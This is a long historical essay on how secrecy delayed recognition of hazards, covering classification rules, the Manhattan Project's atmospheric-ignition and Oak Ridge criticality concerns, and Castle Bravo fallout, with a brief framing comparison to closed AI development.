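# How secrecy delayed the recognition of catastrophic side effects, from nuclear fallout to closed AI programs

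## Kinds of secrecy, and how to tell whether secrecy caused a delay

Several grave side effects of nuclear weapons and industrial products became widely known only years or decades after the first evidence of them. Radioactive fallout from weapons tests is the best-known example. Others include the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions, a design flaw in the reactors at Chernobyl, and the toxicity of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals in non-stick and stain-resistant products. The people who held the evidence often worked inside a classified weapons program, a closed state or a private company, and secrecy sometimes caused the delay. But scientists working in the open also overlook hazards for long periods, and in some cases there was no secret evidence to release. This distinction matters for artificial intelligence because private companies build the most capable AI systems,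 and outside researchers cannot freely look for those systems' failures.

### Kinds of secrecy

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people with a security clearance. The main US rules come from President Barack Obama's executive order, published in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). Under the order, an authorized official must decide that information needs protection, identify the damage its disclosure could do, and set a date for its release, normally within 25 years. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, Quist's chapter in a handbook for people who classify documents at the US Department of Energy, gives an example from the 1960 presidential election. The challenger alleged a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and the incumbent party's candidate could not reveal the secret intelligence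 against that claim.

Restricted Data, the category that covers most nuclear weapon information, is classified without an official having to decide that it should be. Congress created the category in 1946. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, this continued the rigid controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (National Academies, 1995) reproduces the definition in current law. It covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what officials have since removed. The Department of Energy reads this to mean that such information is "born classified". On that reading, a physicist's new finding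 about how a bomb behaves is classified before any official sees it. The 25-year limit does not apply, because the 2009 order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act.

A person with a clearance can see classified information at that level only after signing a nondisclosure agreement, and only if they have a need to know, meaning that the information is necessary for an official task. Harry Truman is the standard example of someone excluded by the need-to-know rule. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said in an interview in the Manhattan Project Voices collection that, as far as he knew, Truman learned of the bomb only when he became president.

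Compartmentalization applies the same principle to a whole organization, so that each person learns only what their own task requires. According to the Nuclear Museum, managers on the Manhattan Project told workers what they needed for their jobs and forbade them to discuss those jobs with anyone except designated supervisors. An exception was the weekly colloquium for senior scientists at Los Alamos, which the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on holding. The modern equivalent of compartmentalization is the special access program, which a few senior officials may set up when they judge the ordinary rules too weak for a particular secret. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may even limit access within the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification, to the office's director.

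In proprietary secrecy, a company withholds information as a trade secret or under confidentiality agreements. For example, a chemical maker may withhold the animal tests of its own product and bind the laboratory by contract not to disclose them. This is the older form of secrecy. Before 1940, Quist writes, the United States had almost no restrictions on the exchange of scientific information, apart from a small amount of military work, trade secrets, and scientists' habit of withholding results so that rivals would not publish first. A company can keep a secret without an official finding that disclosure would cause damage, and no deadline forces it to disclose. But company secrets leak in ways that classification is meant to prevent. Quist cites the economist Eric von Hippel's finding that engineers at competing firms help each other with technical problems when they think their employer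 will not lose a crucial advantage.

The 2009 order bars US officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. For Restricted Data, the Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B* also barred officials from using the category to delay the release of information bearing solely on the environment or on public or worker health. (The department revised those regulations in 2018.) The word "solely" weakened that rule, because a measurement of fallout bears on public health but is also evidence about the bomb that produced it.

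### Who does not know

Calling a hazard "secret" can mean three different things. In the simplest case, people in the program know about the hazard but the public does not. Disclosure would end the public's ignorance at once, and withholding the information can do further damage. Quist thinks the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program, probably lost much of its credibility with Americans through unnecessary secrecy about fallout in the 1950s and 1960s.

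Specialists inside a program may also not know what other insiders know. In ordinary laboratories, much of the news arrives through a colleague who keeps up outside contacts and passes things on, whom communication researchers call a technological gatekeeper. Quist finds no sign of this mechanism in classified fields, where information travels mostly through written reports. Two scientists with equal clearances may be unable to discuss a problem fully because one of them lacks a need to know. It is then misleading to say that "the government knew" about a hazard, because one office had the measurement and another had the people who would have understood it. Wider circulation among cleared staff might have been enough to recognize the hazard, without telling the public.

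Sometimes a danger goes unrecognized because nobody knows about it yet. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects* describes one case. In 1973 Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman pointed out that the fireballs of very large nuclear explosions would carry nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, where the gases would attack the ozone layer that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Two years later a National Research Council study concluded that a nuclear war could destroy about half of the world's ozone. Weapons capable of such large explosions had existed for two decades, but the insight came during research on supersonic aircraft, and there is no indication that anyone had been hiding it.

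Even if nobody knew of the danger, secrecy may still have caused the delay, because it can keep data from people who would have understood them. Classified reports reach few readers, and Quist warns that those readers may all lack the expertise for an exacting review. He quotes a judgment that highly classified programs at the forefront of science "stand a very high chance of going wrong" because they lack public argument and challenge.

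### The questions for each case

The European Environment Agency ran a similar exercise on industrial and environmental hazards. For the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the editors asked specialists on asbestos, radiation, ozone-destroying gases and other hazards to date the first warnings and to trace what people did with them. To isolate the part that secrecy played, the questions have to be a little different:

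- When did the first evidence exist, and who held it?
- When did people able to act on it learn of it?
- When did the public learn of it, including the people at risk?
- Would open research have found the hazard sooner, given the science of the day?

Dates are often hard to set. "Evidence" might mean a worry raised at a meeting, a rough calculation, a measurement or a sick worker, and the choice can move the starting point by years. The agency dates the warning about chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but concedes that some may see missed clues before then. Where archives remain partly closed, we can date only the earliest evidence that has been released. "People able to act" should mean only those who could postpone a test, warn a town or change a design, which excludes a cleared scientist with no such authority. If the evidence took a long time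 to reach someone with that authority, the delay points to a failure inside the organization. If that person learned of it promptly but the public did not, somebody withheld the information.

### Would open research have found it sooner?

This question is counterfactual, and the history of science offers evidence for both answers. The best evidence for "yes" comes from the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus. Quist recounts that within a few weeks in the spring of 1939, groups in the United States, France and the Soviet Union independently measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases. Their figures differed, but all three groups could conclude that a chain reaction was possible. By the end of 1940, six countries had set up groups to look into military uses. When several laboratories are close to solving the same problem, hiding one laboratory's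 result probably delays the discovery by a few months.

But Quist also notes that physicists had missed fission several times before Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported it, even though they were free to publish. The comparison with side effects is even weaker, because the physicists of 1939 were competing to make one of the great discoveries in their field, whereas few people compete to discover that a useful product does harm.

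It is also hard to say who would have done the open research. The Manhattan Project employed most of the world's experts on its subject, which is how Quist explains the good work it did despite being so compartmentalized. If the project had opened its files in 1944, few people outside it would have been qualified to study them. Universities also couldn't explode a bomb to check a theory, so outsiders depended on the program's own measurements, much as outsiders today depend on a company for its employees' medical records. "Open research" therefore has to mean open data as well as freedom to publish, which is a much larger change to imagine than freedom to publish alone.

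Hindsight can also mislead, because a memo that reads today as an unmistakable warning may have sat in a pile of others that came to nothing. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the European Environment Agency's contributors were told to judge decisions by the spirit of the times. Slides on the project in CHE's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013) distinguish what people knew from what they could have known with the tools they had. Collections of disasters also leave out false alarms, a gap the agency acknowledged in its first volume and tried to fill in its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

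We can still judge whether secrecy caused a delay. During the war, German physicists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on it as a material for reactors. American physicists had the correct value but kept it out of print. Secrecy clearly prolonged the error, as the Americans hoped it would, because only their decision not to publish kept the Germans from learning of their mistake. The ozone finding is at the other extreme. Chemists worked out how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone only around 1970, so releasing weapons files in 1955 would probably have changed little. Most cases fall between these two.

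### Rival causes

The most innocent alternative explanation for a delay is that the science was immature. The National Academies appendix describes analysts in the 1960s who studied the wider environmental effects of nuclear war without critical data and with assumptions that later proved wrong. One of them suspected very severe effects but could not make a convincing case. If immature science caused a delay, the best-informed insiders should have known as little as everyone else.

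Delays caused by the separation of disciplines leave different evidence, because the necessary findings were all published, but in journals that different people read. The European Environment Agency complains of "compartmentalised science", and the security term fits, since academic specialization can divide knowledge much as a security officer does. Research on the asteroid that may have killed the dinosaurs helped revive the study of nuclear war's effects on climate, a connection nobody had planned.

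Lack of interest is harder to document, because people seldom write down what they chose to ignore. The sign of it is that people with full access to the information did not investigate. American strategists, for example, settled on blast as the main effect of a nuclear weapon, reasoning that every explosion produces it, and treated fire and fallout as secondary, although cleared analysts could have studied either one further.

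In deliberate denial, insiders know one thing and tell the public another. The 2013 volume from the European Environment Agency describes businesses that ignored early warnings and manufactured doubt about the science behind them. Governments have done the same as formal policy. In their conversation on secrecy, Galison and Proctor recall a Polish censor who defected to Sweden in the 1970s with a book of instructions on what to suppress, including "disasters and toxicities". Denial is hard to separate from secrecy, because a false reassurance lasts longer when the contrary evidence is kept secret. If internal documents become public, they usually settle whether insiders knew the truth.

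These causes can operate together, and even prompt recognition of a harm may not lead to action. The European agency judged that a lack of political will mattered even more in its cases than a lack of information. A government that reads a clear public warning and does nothing has delayed action for reasons other than secrecy.

### Terms for nuclear explosions and AI

A nuclear explosion gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium and, in a hydrogen bomb, also from fusing light ones. Splitting nuclei leaves fragments called fission products, most of which are radioactive. Two of them are iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days and collects in the thyroid gland, and strontium-90, which loses half in about 29 years and collects in bone. Yield is the energy of the explosion, stated as an equivalent weight of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield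 of about 15 kilotons (thousand tons). The American Bravo test of 1954 reached 15 megatons (million tons), a thousand times as much.

The side effects of a nuclear explosion depend largely on its height. In a surface burst, the fireball touches the ground and draws up soil. Fission products stick to the soil, and the heavier grains come down within hours as fallout downwind. If the fireball doesn't touch the ground, the radioactive residue is much finer and can travel a long way before it settles. A high-altitude burst, tens or hundreds of kilometers up, causes little blast or local fallout below, but its radiation strikes the upper atmosphere and produces an electromagnetic pulse, a brief surge of radio-frequency energy that can damage electrical equipment across a wide area.

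An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model's output scores better against examples or rewards. Engineers choose the data and the scoring, but they do not write the resulting behavior line by line. They learn much of what a new model will do only by trying it, and a systematic trial is called an evaluation. A developer can therefore guard the weights as its most valuable secret without knowing about a failure they can cause.

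Anyone who has the weights can run the model without limits, alter it and study its inner workings, while a customer who uses it through a website sees only its inputs and outputs. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, either before releasing it or without ever releasing it, so staff may rely on a model that the public has never heard of. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model or examines its safeguards, usually with whatever access the developer agrees to give.

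## Two hazards found inside the Manhattan Project: atmospheric ignition and the Oak Ridge uranium stores

The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from the public and from most of its own employees, yet physicists inside it recognized two grave hazards before either had hurt anyone. They asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they discovered that staff at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were handling enriched uranium in a way that could have killed people there. Secrecy does not always hide a hazard, but in this case it determined who assessed the atmospheric risk and helped create the danger at Oak Ridge.

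### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In June 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who had just taken charge of the physics of the bomb, called a conference at Berkeley. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists nine participants, including Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They spent much of their time on Teller's idea for a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would set off fusion. Teller also asked whether a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, starting a reaction that might spread through the whole atmosphere.

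Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, whose transcript appears in the science writer John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller quickly accepted the result, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, whose calculations Bethe considered much better than his own.

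By the time of Trinity, the first nuclear test, on July 16, 1945, the worry about igniting the atmosphere had become a joke. The Los Alamos historian Alan Carr (2021) recounts in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that Enrico Fermi took bets on whether a successful test would destroy the world. General Groves disliked this at first but later decided that it had steadied people's nerves. But the physicist Emilio Segrè (1993) recalls in *A Mind Always in Motion* that when he saw the flash, he thought for an instant that the air might be catching fire, although he knew that his colleagues had ruled this out. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, had the same thought. Bethe told Horgan that it never occurred to him, because he worried only that a component he had helped design would fail.

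Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is radiation from electrons, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three physicists assumed a rate they considered extravagantly high, and they made similarly pessimistic assumptions about other uncertainties. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. It troubled them that the margin narrowed as the air grew hotter, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures, and a further cooling effect would then help to stop the reaction.

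"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. However, some more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might do worldwide damage through its shock and radioactive contamination. The paper called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

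This is more guarded than Bethe's recollection that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity. The reasoning that reassured people in July 1945 was probably similar, but LA-602 dates from a year after the test, so it can't confirm that. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. But he was answering doubts about the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller analysis confirming that the physicists were right. It found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

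### Who judged the risk

The public could read about the question by March 1946, when Bethe published an answer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, less than four years after Teller had raised it and eight months after Trinity. It became notorious only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the magazine *American Weekly*. According to Buck, Compton said that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, and that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of disaster at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe later replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of such a disaster. He told Horgan that Compton had remained uneasy because he had never seen the calculations.

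It is hard to see where a figure like one in three million could have come from. LA-602 gives a ratio between energy lost and energy gained, which is a margin of safety, not a probability. Turning it into odds would have required an estimate of the chance that the physicists had made a mistake or overlooked a reaction, and LA-602 contains no such estimate.

Very few people were in a position to find a mistake. Teller raised the worry, chose Konopinski to check it, and then helped write the report. Konopinski had himself attended the Berkeley conference. In Bethe's account, the question went no higher than Compton before the test, although Groves evidently knew enough to object to Fermi's bets. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a recollection that Hitler was told of a related uncertainty, that physicists could not promise to keep a chain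 reaction under control, and was "plainly not delighted". Telling Hitler did not amount to a review of the work, because he could not have checked the physics.

An outside review might have added little, since the insiders reached the correct answer and few qualified people remained outside the project. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the procedure was sound, because similar expert groups made serious errors. Los Alamos, for example, underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. The calculation itself needed little protection, since it concerned ordinary air and Bethe could discuss it in print within months of the war's end. Asking the question during the war would have revealed that the United States was working on a bomb, but Groves could still have shown the calculation to cleared physicists on other war projects, who had no stake in the test going ahead.

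The physicist Percy Bridgman, who was about to win a Nobel Prize for his research on high pressures, raised a different objection in March 1946, when he wrote to Bethe to ask whether an underwater nuclear test that the Navy and the Army were preparing might set off a reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what will happen in wholly new territory, and that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He also feared that the public might turn against science if scientists seemed careless about this risk. Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, passed the letter to Groves, but it is unclear whether anything changed as a result.

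Checking the calculations would not have answered Bridgman's objection. Physicists can calculate how small a risk is, but deciding whether to take it on behalf of everyone on Earth requires a judgment that physics can't provide. The people who made that decision in 1945 had no mandate from the others who would bear the risk, and secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from objecting until after the test.

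### The uranium stores at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, from the much more common uranium-238. If enough enriched uranium collects in one place, a chain reaction can start by itself. Such a criticality accident can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not have the force of a bomb. The amount of uranium needed depends on the surroundings and is far smaller in water, which slows the neutrons and makes them more likely to split nuclei.

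Most people at Oak Ridge knew none of this. Richard Feynman, then a young group leader in Bethe's division, says in *Los Alamos From Below* that the senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be, and that those under them did not know what they were making at all. He says that Oak Ridge kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong despite written instructions from Los Alamos, and that Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. The Army resisted, because its policy was to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè did go, he saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they meant to handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it wouldn't explode. The question alarmed them, and the Army took their alarm as proof that it should have told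 them nothing.

The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much material a bomb required and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much. But it did not know that water reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction, so it overlooked the hazard in the chemistry rooms.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where material would collect, while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together. Robert Christy was to deliver the results, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went in his place. By his own account, Feynman found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes stored on the other side of the wall.

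The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the reasons for them. Feynman objected that people could not "obey a bunch of rules unless they understand how it works". Oppenheimer had also given him the threat that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed. Feynman explained to the meeting how neutrons behave, which was basic knowledge at Los Alamos but new to his audience.

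The company's engineers set up groups to make such calculations themselves and began to redesign the plant. When Feynman returned some months later to inspect the drawings, he pointed at a symbol, unsure whether it meant a valve or a window, and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes back and forth and found that he had pointed to a real fault, which a list of rules would not have enabled them to do.

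### Where the accounts disagree

In Segrè's account, Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge at once, with the chemist Richard Dodson, because nobody had checked whether the process might accumulate enough material to start a nuclear reaction. The two men inspected the plant and found several spots that were "outright dangerous", which they "duly corrected". Segrè does not mention Feynman, trouble with measurements, or a chance encounter with a container in this passage. Neither Segrè nor Feynman dates his own visit, although Feynman places Segrè's when the plant was only beginning to produce tiny amounts of uranium-235.

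Each man is more reliable about his own trip than about the other's. Feynman was not present when Segrè saw the container, so he must have heard about it from someone else, and he told the story to amuse an audience. Segrè wrote as an old man, but his widow says they spent months checking his memoirs against notes, letters and documents. Profiles of Feynman by the Nuclear Museum and the National Park Service confirm that he did safety work at Oak Ridge, and the museum's also says that he helped engineers with procedures for storing material. Neither profile supports the details of his story, such as the colonel's five minutes at the window.

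The disagreement matters for judging secrecy's role. If Segrè is right, someone at Los Alamos with a view of the whole project thought to ask about Oak Ridge and sent two experts to find out. In Feynman's version, the danger was discovered by luck, on a trip the Army had tried to prevent. They agree on the cause. Segrè writes that the local chemists had not considered the danger "because of compartmentalization". He too was under orders to reveal nothing secret, but he judged it "better to stretch secrecy rules than to incur a nuclear disaster".

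Segrè was describing the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium with magnets, but the designers of K-25, a separate plant that used gas, seem to have done better. Callihan (1985), in *Comments on the "Weinberg" Issue*, wrote that he was confident they had recognized the possibility of unwanted nuclear reactions early and had provided against it as far as the knowledge of the day allowed. He was giving credit to the company that ran the plant, and he offers no documents for the design period. He is more specific about what came later, writing that K-25 set up a safety study in 1945 and that Louis Slotin of Los Alamos supervised experiments for it in early 1946.

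Understanding the danger did not guarantee safety. Slotin died in a criticality accident at Los Alamos in May 1946, and his colleague Harry Daghlian had died in another the year before. Carr records that both had monitored radiation levels during the assembly of the Trinity device. Few people knew the hazard better. The Oak Ridge chemists did not know about it, so they could not choose to take precautions.

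The physicists at Berkeley in 1942 had all the information then available for judging the danger to the atmosphere, and Teller could put his question directly to Bethe. When the work moved to Los Alamos, the scientists fought to keep this freedom. Hawkins and colleagues record that many were "vigorously opposed to compartmentalization", and that the Army let them talk freely inside the laboratory in return for isolation and stricter controls around it. At Oak Ridge, the Army knew how much uranium a bomb required, the chemists knew where it was piling up, and physicists a thousand miles away knew how water would affect the risk of a chain reaction. Secrecy rules kept them from combining this knowledge, which made routine storage hazardous. Removing the hazard required only permission to explain the physics to the people already handling the uranium, without telling the public or any outside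 scientist.

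## Castle Bravo and the public discovery of fallout, 1949 to 1955

Unlike the dangers that physicists found at Berkeley and Oak Ridge, which never harmed anyone outside the Manhattan Project, fallout harmed outsiders because the wind carries it to people who know nothing about the test that produced it. American scientists had been studying it in secret for five years when a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo dropped it on inhabited Pacific islands on March 1, 1954. The government did not release its figures on fallout to the public for almost another year.

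### The secret studies

Testers already knew that fallout could travel. In 1948, after an 18-kiloton test in the Marshall Islands, a rain squall deposited traces of radioactivity on a naval station 423 miles away. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, dates the first use of the word "fallout" to that test series.

Early in 1949 the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, Carroll Wilson, asked how exploding many bombs would affect plants and animals by contaminating air, water and soil. In *Project Gabriel*, Warren (1952) told the Commission's advisers that Nicholas Smith of Oak Ridge National Laboratory had taken on the study, also code-named Project Gabriel, and had reported in November 1949 and November 1951. Smith identified strontium-90 as the main long-term danger. The body treats strontium much as it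 treats calcium, so strontium-90 that settles on soil can pass through grass and milk into growing bone.

In 1949 the Commission's advisers thought it would take about 3,000 bombs, exploded over 350,000 square miles within one growing season, to do serious harm by contaminating crops. They considered radiation from fallout on the ground negligible except very close to an explosion. The Commission later reopened the study, known as the Gabriel Project. According to Smith's *Gabriel Project, Reopened*, Shields Warren, the Commission's director of biology and medicine, wanted to know whether two newer test series allowed a firmer estimate of the chance of "large scale disaster" from the debris.

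In the summer of 1953 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, held a conference to review the problem. The conference led to Project Sunshine, a worldwide search for strontium-90 in soil, rain, dairy products and human bones. RAND's classified report *Worldwide Effects of Atomic Weapons* (1953) supported Gabriel's conclusion about strontium-90 but did not specify a harmful dose, because "the magnitude of the dosages is unknown". RAND issued an unclassified version about three years later with little change to the text, which suggests that most of it had never needed to be secret.

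Gabriel and Sunshine mainly studied worldwide fallout over decades, the right scale for strontium-90. Bravo did its immediate harm within two days and a few hundred miles, through short-lived fission products that fell on people and the ground around them. Those running the projects knew their data on such local fallout were poor. Monitors at the Pacific tests had concentrated on protecting test personnel, and practical difficulties had kept them from measuring much of what fell farther away. RAND was studying fallout from single explosions and expected to finish a report around January 1954, two months before Bravo.

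### The forecast

By then the United States had exploded one very large bomb at ground level, the 10.4-megaton Mike test of November 1952. Before the test, the military task force running it moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. Afterwards its monitors could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. Many people concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, the calm layer of air that begins at about 60,000 feet in the tropics, where fine dust can drift for months. The task force's weather officer even proposed relaxing the rule that high-altitude winds must blow away from inhabited islands.

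His superiors kept the rule but planned the 1954 series, Operation Castle, on the assumption that people could stay on the nearby atolls. Kunkle and Ristvet attribute this assumption partly to the misleading result from Mike and partly to budget cuts. The planners were to make "every effort" to avoid evacuating islanders.

Forecasters predicted where fallout would land by combining the expected shape of the cloud with the winds at each height and the speed at which particles fall. They added safety margins, such as allowing for twelve hours of significant fallout when experience suggested six. But they wrongly assumed that the cloud's dangerous debris would come from a column 15 miles wide that ended at the bottom of the stratosphere, and that anything higher would fall too late and too thinly to hurt anyone.

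Bravo exploded at 6:45 a.m. on an artificial islet on the reef of Bikini Atoll. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the explosion yielded 15 megatons, not the 6 its planners expected. A material the designers had assumed to be inert had added energy. The fireball drew up about ten million tons of pulverized coral, and within ten minutes the top of the cloud was 75 miles wide and resting on the bottom of the stratosphere. Coarse grains began falling from the cloud almost at once. Alvin Graves, the task force's scientific director, conceded that month that Bravo did not support the theory that significant fallout "does not come from the stratosphere".

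The yield was less of a surprise than people later supposed. On February 18, Los Alamos had sent Graves an upper limit of about 15 megatons, which it did not expect but wanted him to allow for in safety planning. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the expected yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series also produced a stratospheric cloud, which was 45 miles wide after ten minutes. A smaller Bravo would probably have dropped less fallout on the islands, but it is hard to believe that a cloud that wide would have missed them.

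There had been some warnings before Bravo. Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported in July 1953 that some of Mike's fallout might have come from the stratosphere. The task force treated the question as academic because it estimated that such particles would take more than twelve hours to come down. The same year, Thomas Shipman, who led the health division at Los Alamos, warned that there could never be "any positive assurance" that fallout would miss inhabited islands. Norair Lulejian, an Air Force officer, claimed after Bravo that scaling up the results of a small explosion in Nevada would have shown the danger. But Kunkle and Ristvet found that Navy scientists had done so months earlier, and that their map showed the fallout missing the inhabited atolls.

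Secrecy probably did little to cause this part of the failure. Outside experts might have questioned the assumption about the stratosphere, because volcanic eruptions also drop coarse ash quickly while leaving fine dust aloft. But they could not have known how much coarse material a bomb would lift so high, because the only comparable test was Mike, and its results were misleading.

### Two days of exposure

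That day 64 people were on Rongelap Island, more than a hundred miles east of Bikini. At about 10 a.m. a fine powder began to settle on the island. The schoolteacher, Billiet Edmond, dismissed his pupils at 11:30 and saw the leaves of the coconut and breadfruit trees turning white. The islanders had seen the flash and felt the shock that morning, and they guessed where the powder came from. Jabwe, the local health practitioner, closed the wells and cisterns and told people not to drink from them. American officials had informed Rongelap's leaders in February that tests were coming, but nobody had told the islanders what to do about fallout.

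On Rongerik, the next atoll to the east, 28 American servicemen ran a weather station that had an automatic radiation recorder. Nobody had trained them to interpret it, and one sergeant called it "one screwy recorder". At 2:50 p.m. the pen went off the top of its scale, which ended at a tenth of a roentgen an hour. (The roentgen was the standard unit of exposure to radiation. The Commission later estimated that about 500 roentgens over a day and a half would endanger the lives of half the people exposed.)

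The servicemen's message reached the right specialist on the command ship at about 4 p.m. The commanders doubted the recorder because a search plane they believed to be near Rongerik had already reported no contamination. The plane had changed its route and never flown near the atoll. At 8 p.m. the commanders ordered two survey flights, but errors in the ship's radio room delayed both orders by about twelve hours. Kunkle and Ristvet judge that by 9 p.m. the commanders had enough information to deduce that both Rongerik and Rongelap would need to be evacuated.

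The next morning a radiation monitor, Captain Louis Chrestensen, flew to Rongerik, found dangerous levels of radiation and began an evacuation on his own initiative. Early that afternoon a survey plane confirmed the danger at Rongelap. At about 6:30 p.m., almost 36 hours after the explosion, a team landed there, measured 1.4 roentgens an hour in the village and told people to wash and stay indoors. A seaplane and a destroyer evacuated the islanders the following morning.

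Kunkle and Ristvet give these distances and estimates of whole-body exposure, most of which date from 1954:

| Atoll | Miles from the explosion | People | Dose in roentgens | Date of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailinginae | 90 | 18 | 80 | March 3 |
| Rongelap | 125 | 64 | 130 | March 3 |
| Rongerik | 155 | 28 | 78 | March 2 |
| Utirik | 315 | 154 | 17 | March 4 |
| Ailuk | 315 | about 400 | 13 | None |

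The limit for the task force's own personnel was 3.9 roentgens. Two more destroyers had become available and could have carried all the people of Ailuk, but the commanders left them there because they expected the islanders' dose to cause no medical problems. Evacuation also had risks, since two raft loads of people had almost overturned in the surf at Utirik. But the islanders who stayed also took in fallout with their food and water, and the dose estimates leave out this exposure.

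When the Rongelap people reached the naval base at Kwajalein, 18 of them had itching or burning skin and eyes, nausea or loss of appetite. Over the next few weeks many developed skin burns and lost hair, and their blood counts fell.

Most of what went wrong in these two days had little to do with secrecy. Untrained observers, a misleading report from an aircraft and a muddled radio room would have delayed an unclassified operation just as much. The Navy's Pacific command had also declined to set aside ships or planes for an emergency evacuation. The lack of instructions to the islanders is harder to excuse, since telling them to wash and to cover their water would have revealed nothing about the bomb. Washing would probably have prevented many of the burns, which came from particles on bare skin, though it would not have stopped the penetrating gamma rays.

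The Japanese fishing boat *Fukuryu Maru*, usually called the *Lucky Dragon*, was about 85 miles east of the explosion with 23 men aboard. It was outside the official danger area, by 14 miles according to the National Security Archive and by about 25 according to Kunkle and Ristvet. The boundary gave no protection because it was meant to stop foreign powers from learning the yields of the bombs. The crew had no warning of the test, and the task force's radar searches missed the boat. Later research put the crew's exposure at about 290 roentgens.

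### How the facts came out

Before Castle Bravo, the public knew only that the United States would be testing in the Pacific in 1954. On March 11 the Commission announced that a routine test had unexpectedly exposed 28 Americans and 236 islanders to some radioactivity, and that all were well. Three days later the *Lucky Dragon* docked at Yaizu with a sick crew, and by March 16 the story was in the international press. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested to President Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy ship".

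At a news conference on March 31, Strauss said that the wind had shifted and carried the fallout over the islands. On April 9 the task force cabled the Commission that the winds had differed only slightly from the forecast. In a memorandum, the task force's commander and Graves put the difference at about 10 degrees in the important upper levels, within the normal error. Yet Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, still referred to "an unexpected shift" in the high winds. Blaming the wind suggested that the forecasters' method was sound and they had been unlucky, but they had misjudged the source of the fallout.

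American specialists went to Japan to help with the crew, but for security reasons they would not tell the Japanese doctors what the ash contained. Japanese chemists analyzed it themselves and found many fission products. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so the results reached the newspapers, which annoyed the American embassy. By the end of April, Japanese doctors had publicly asked how to remove strontium-90 from bone marrow.

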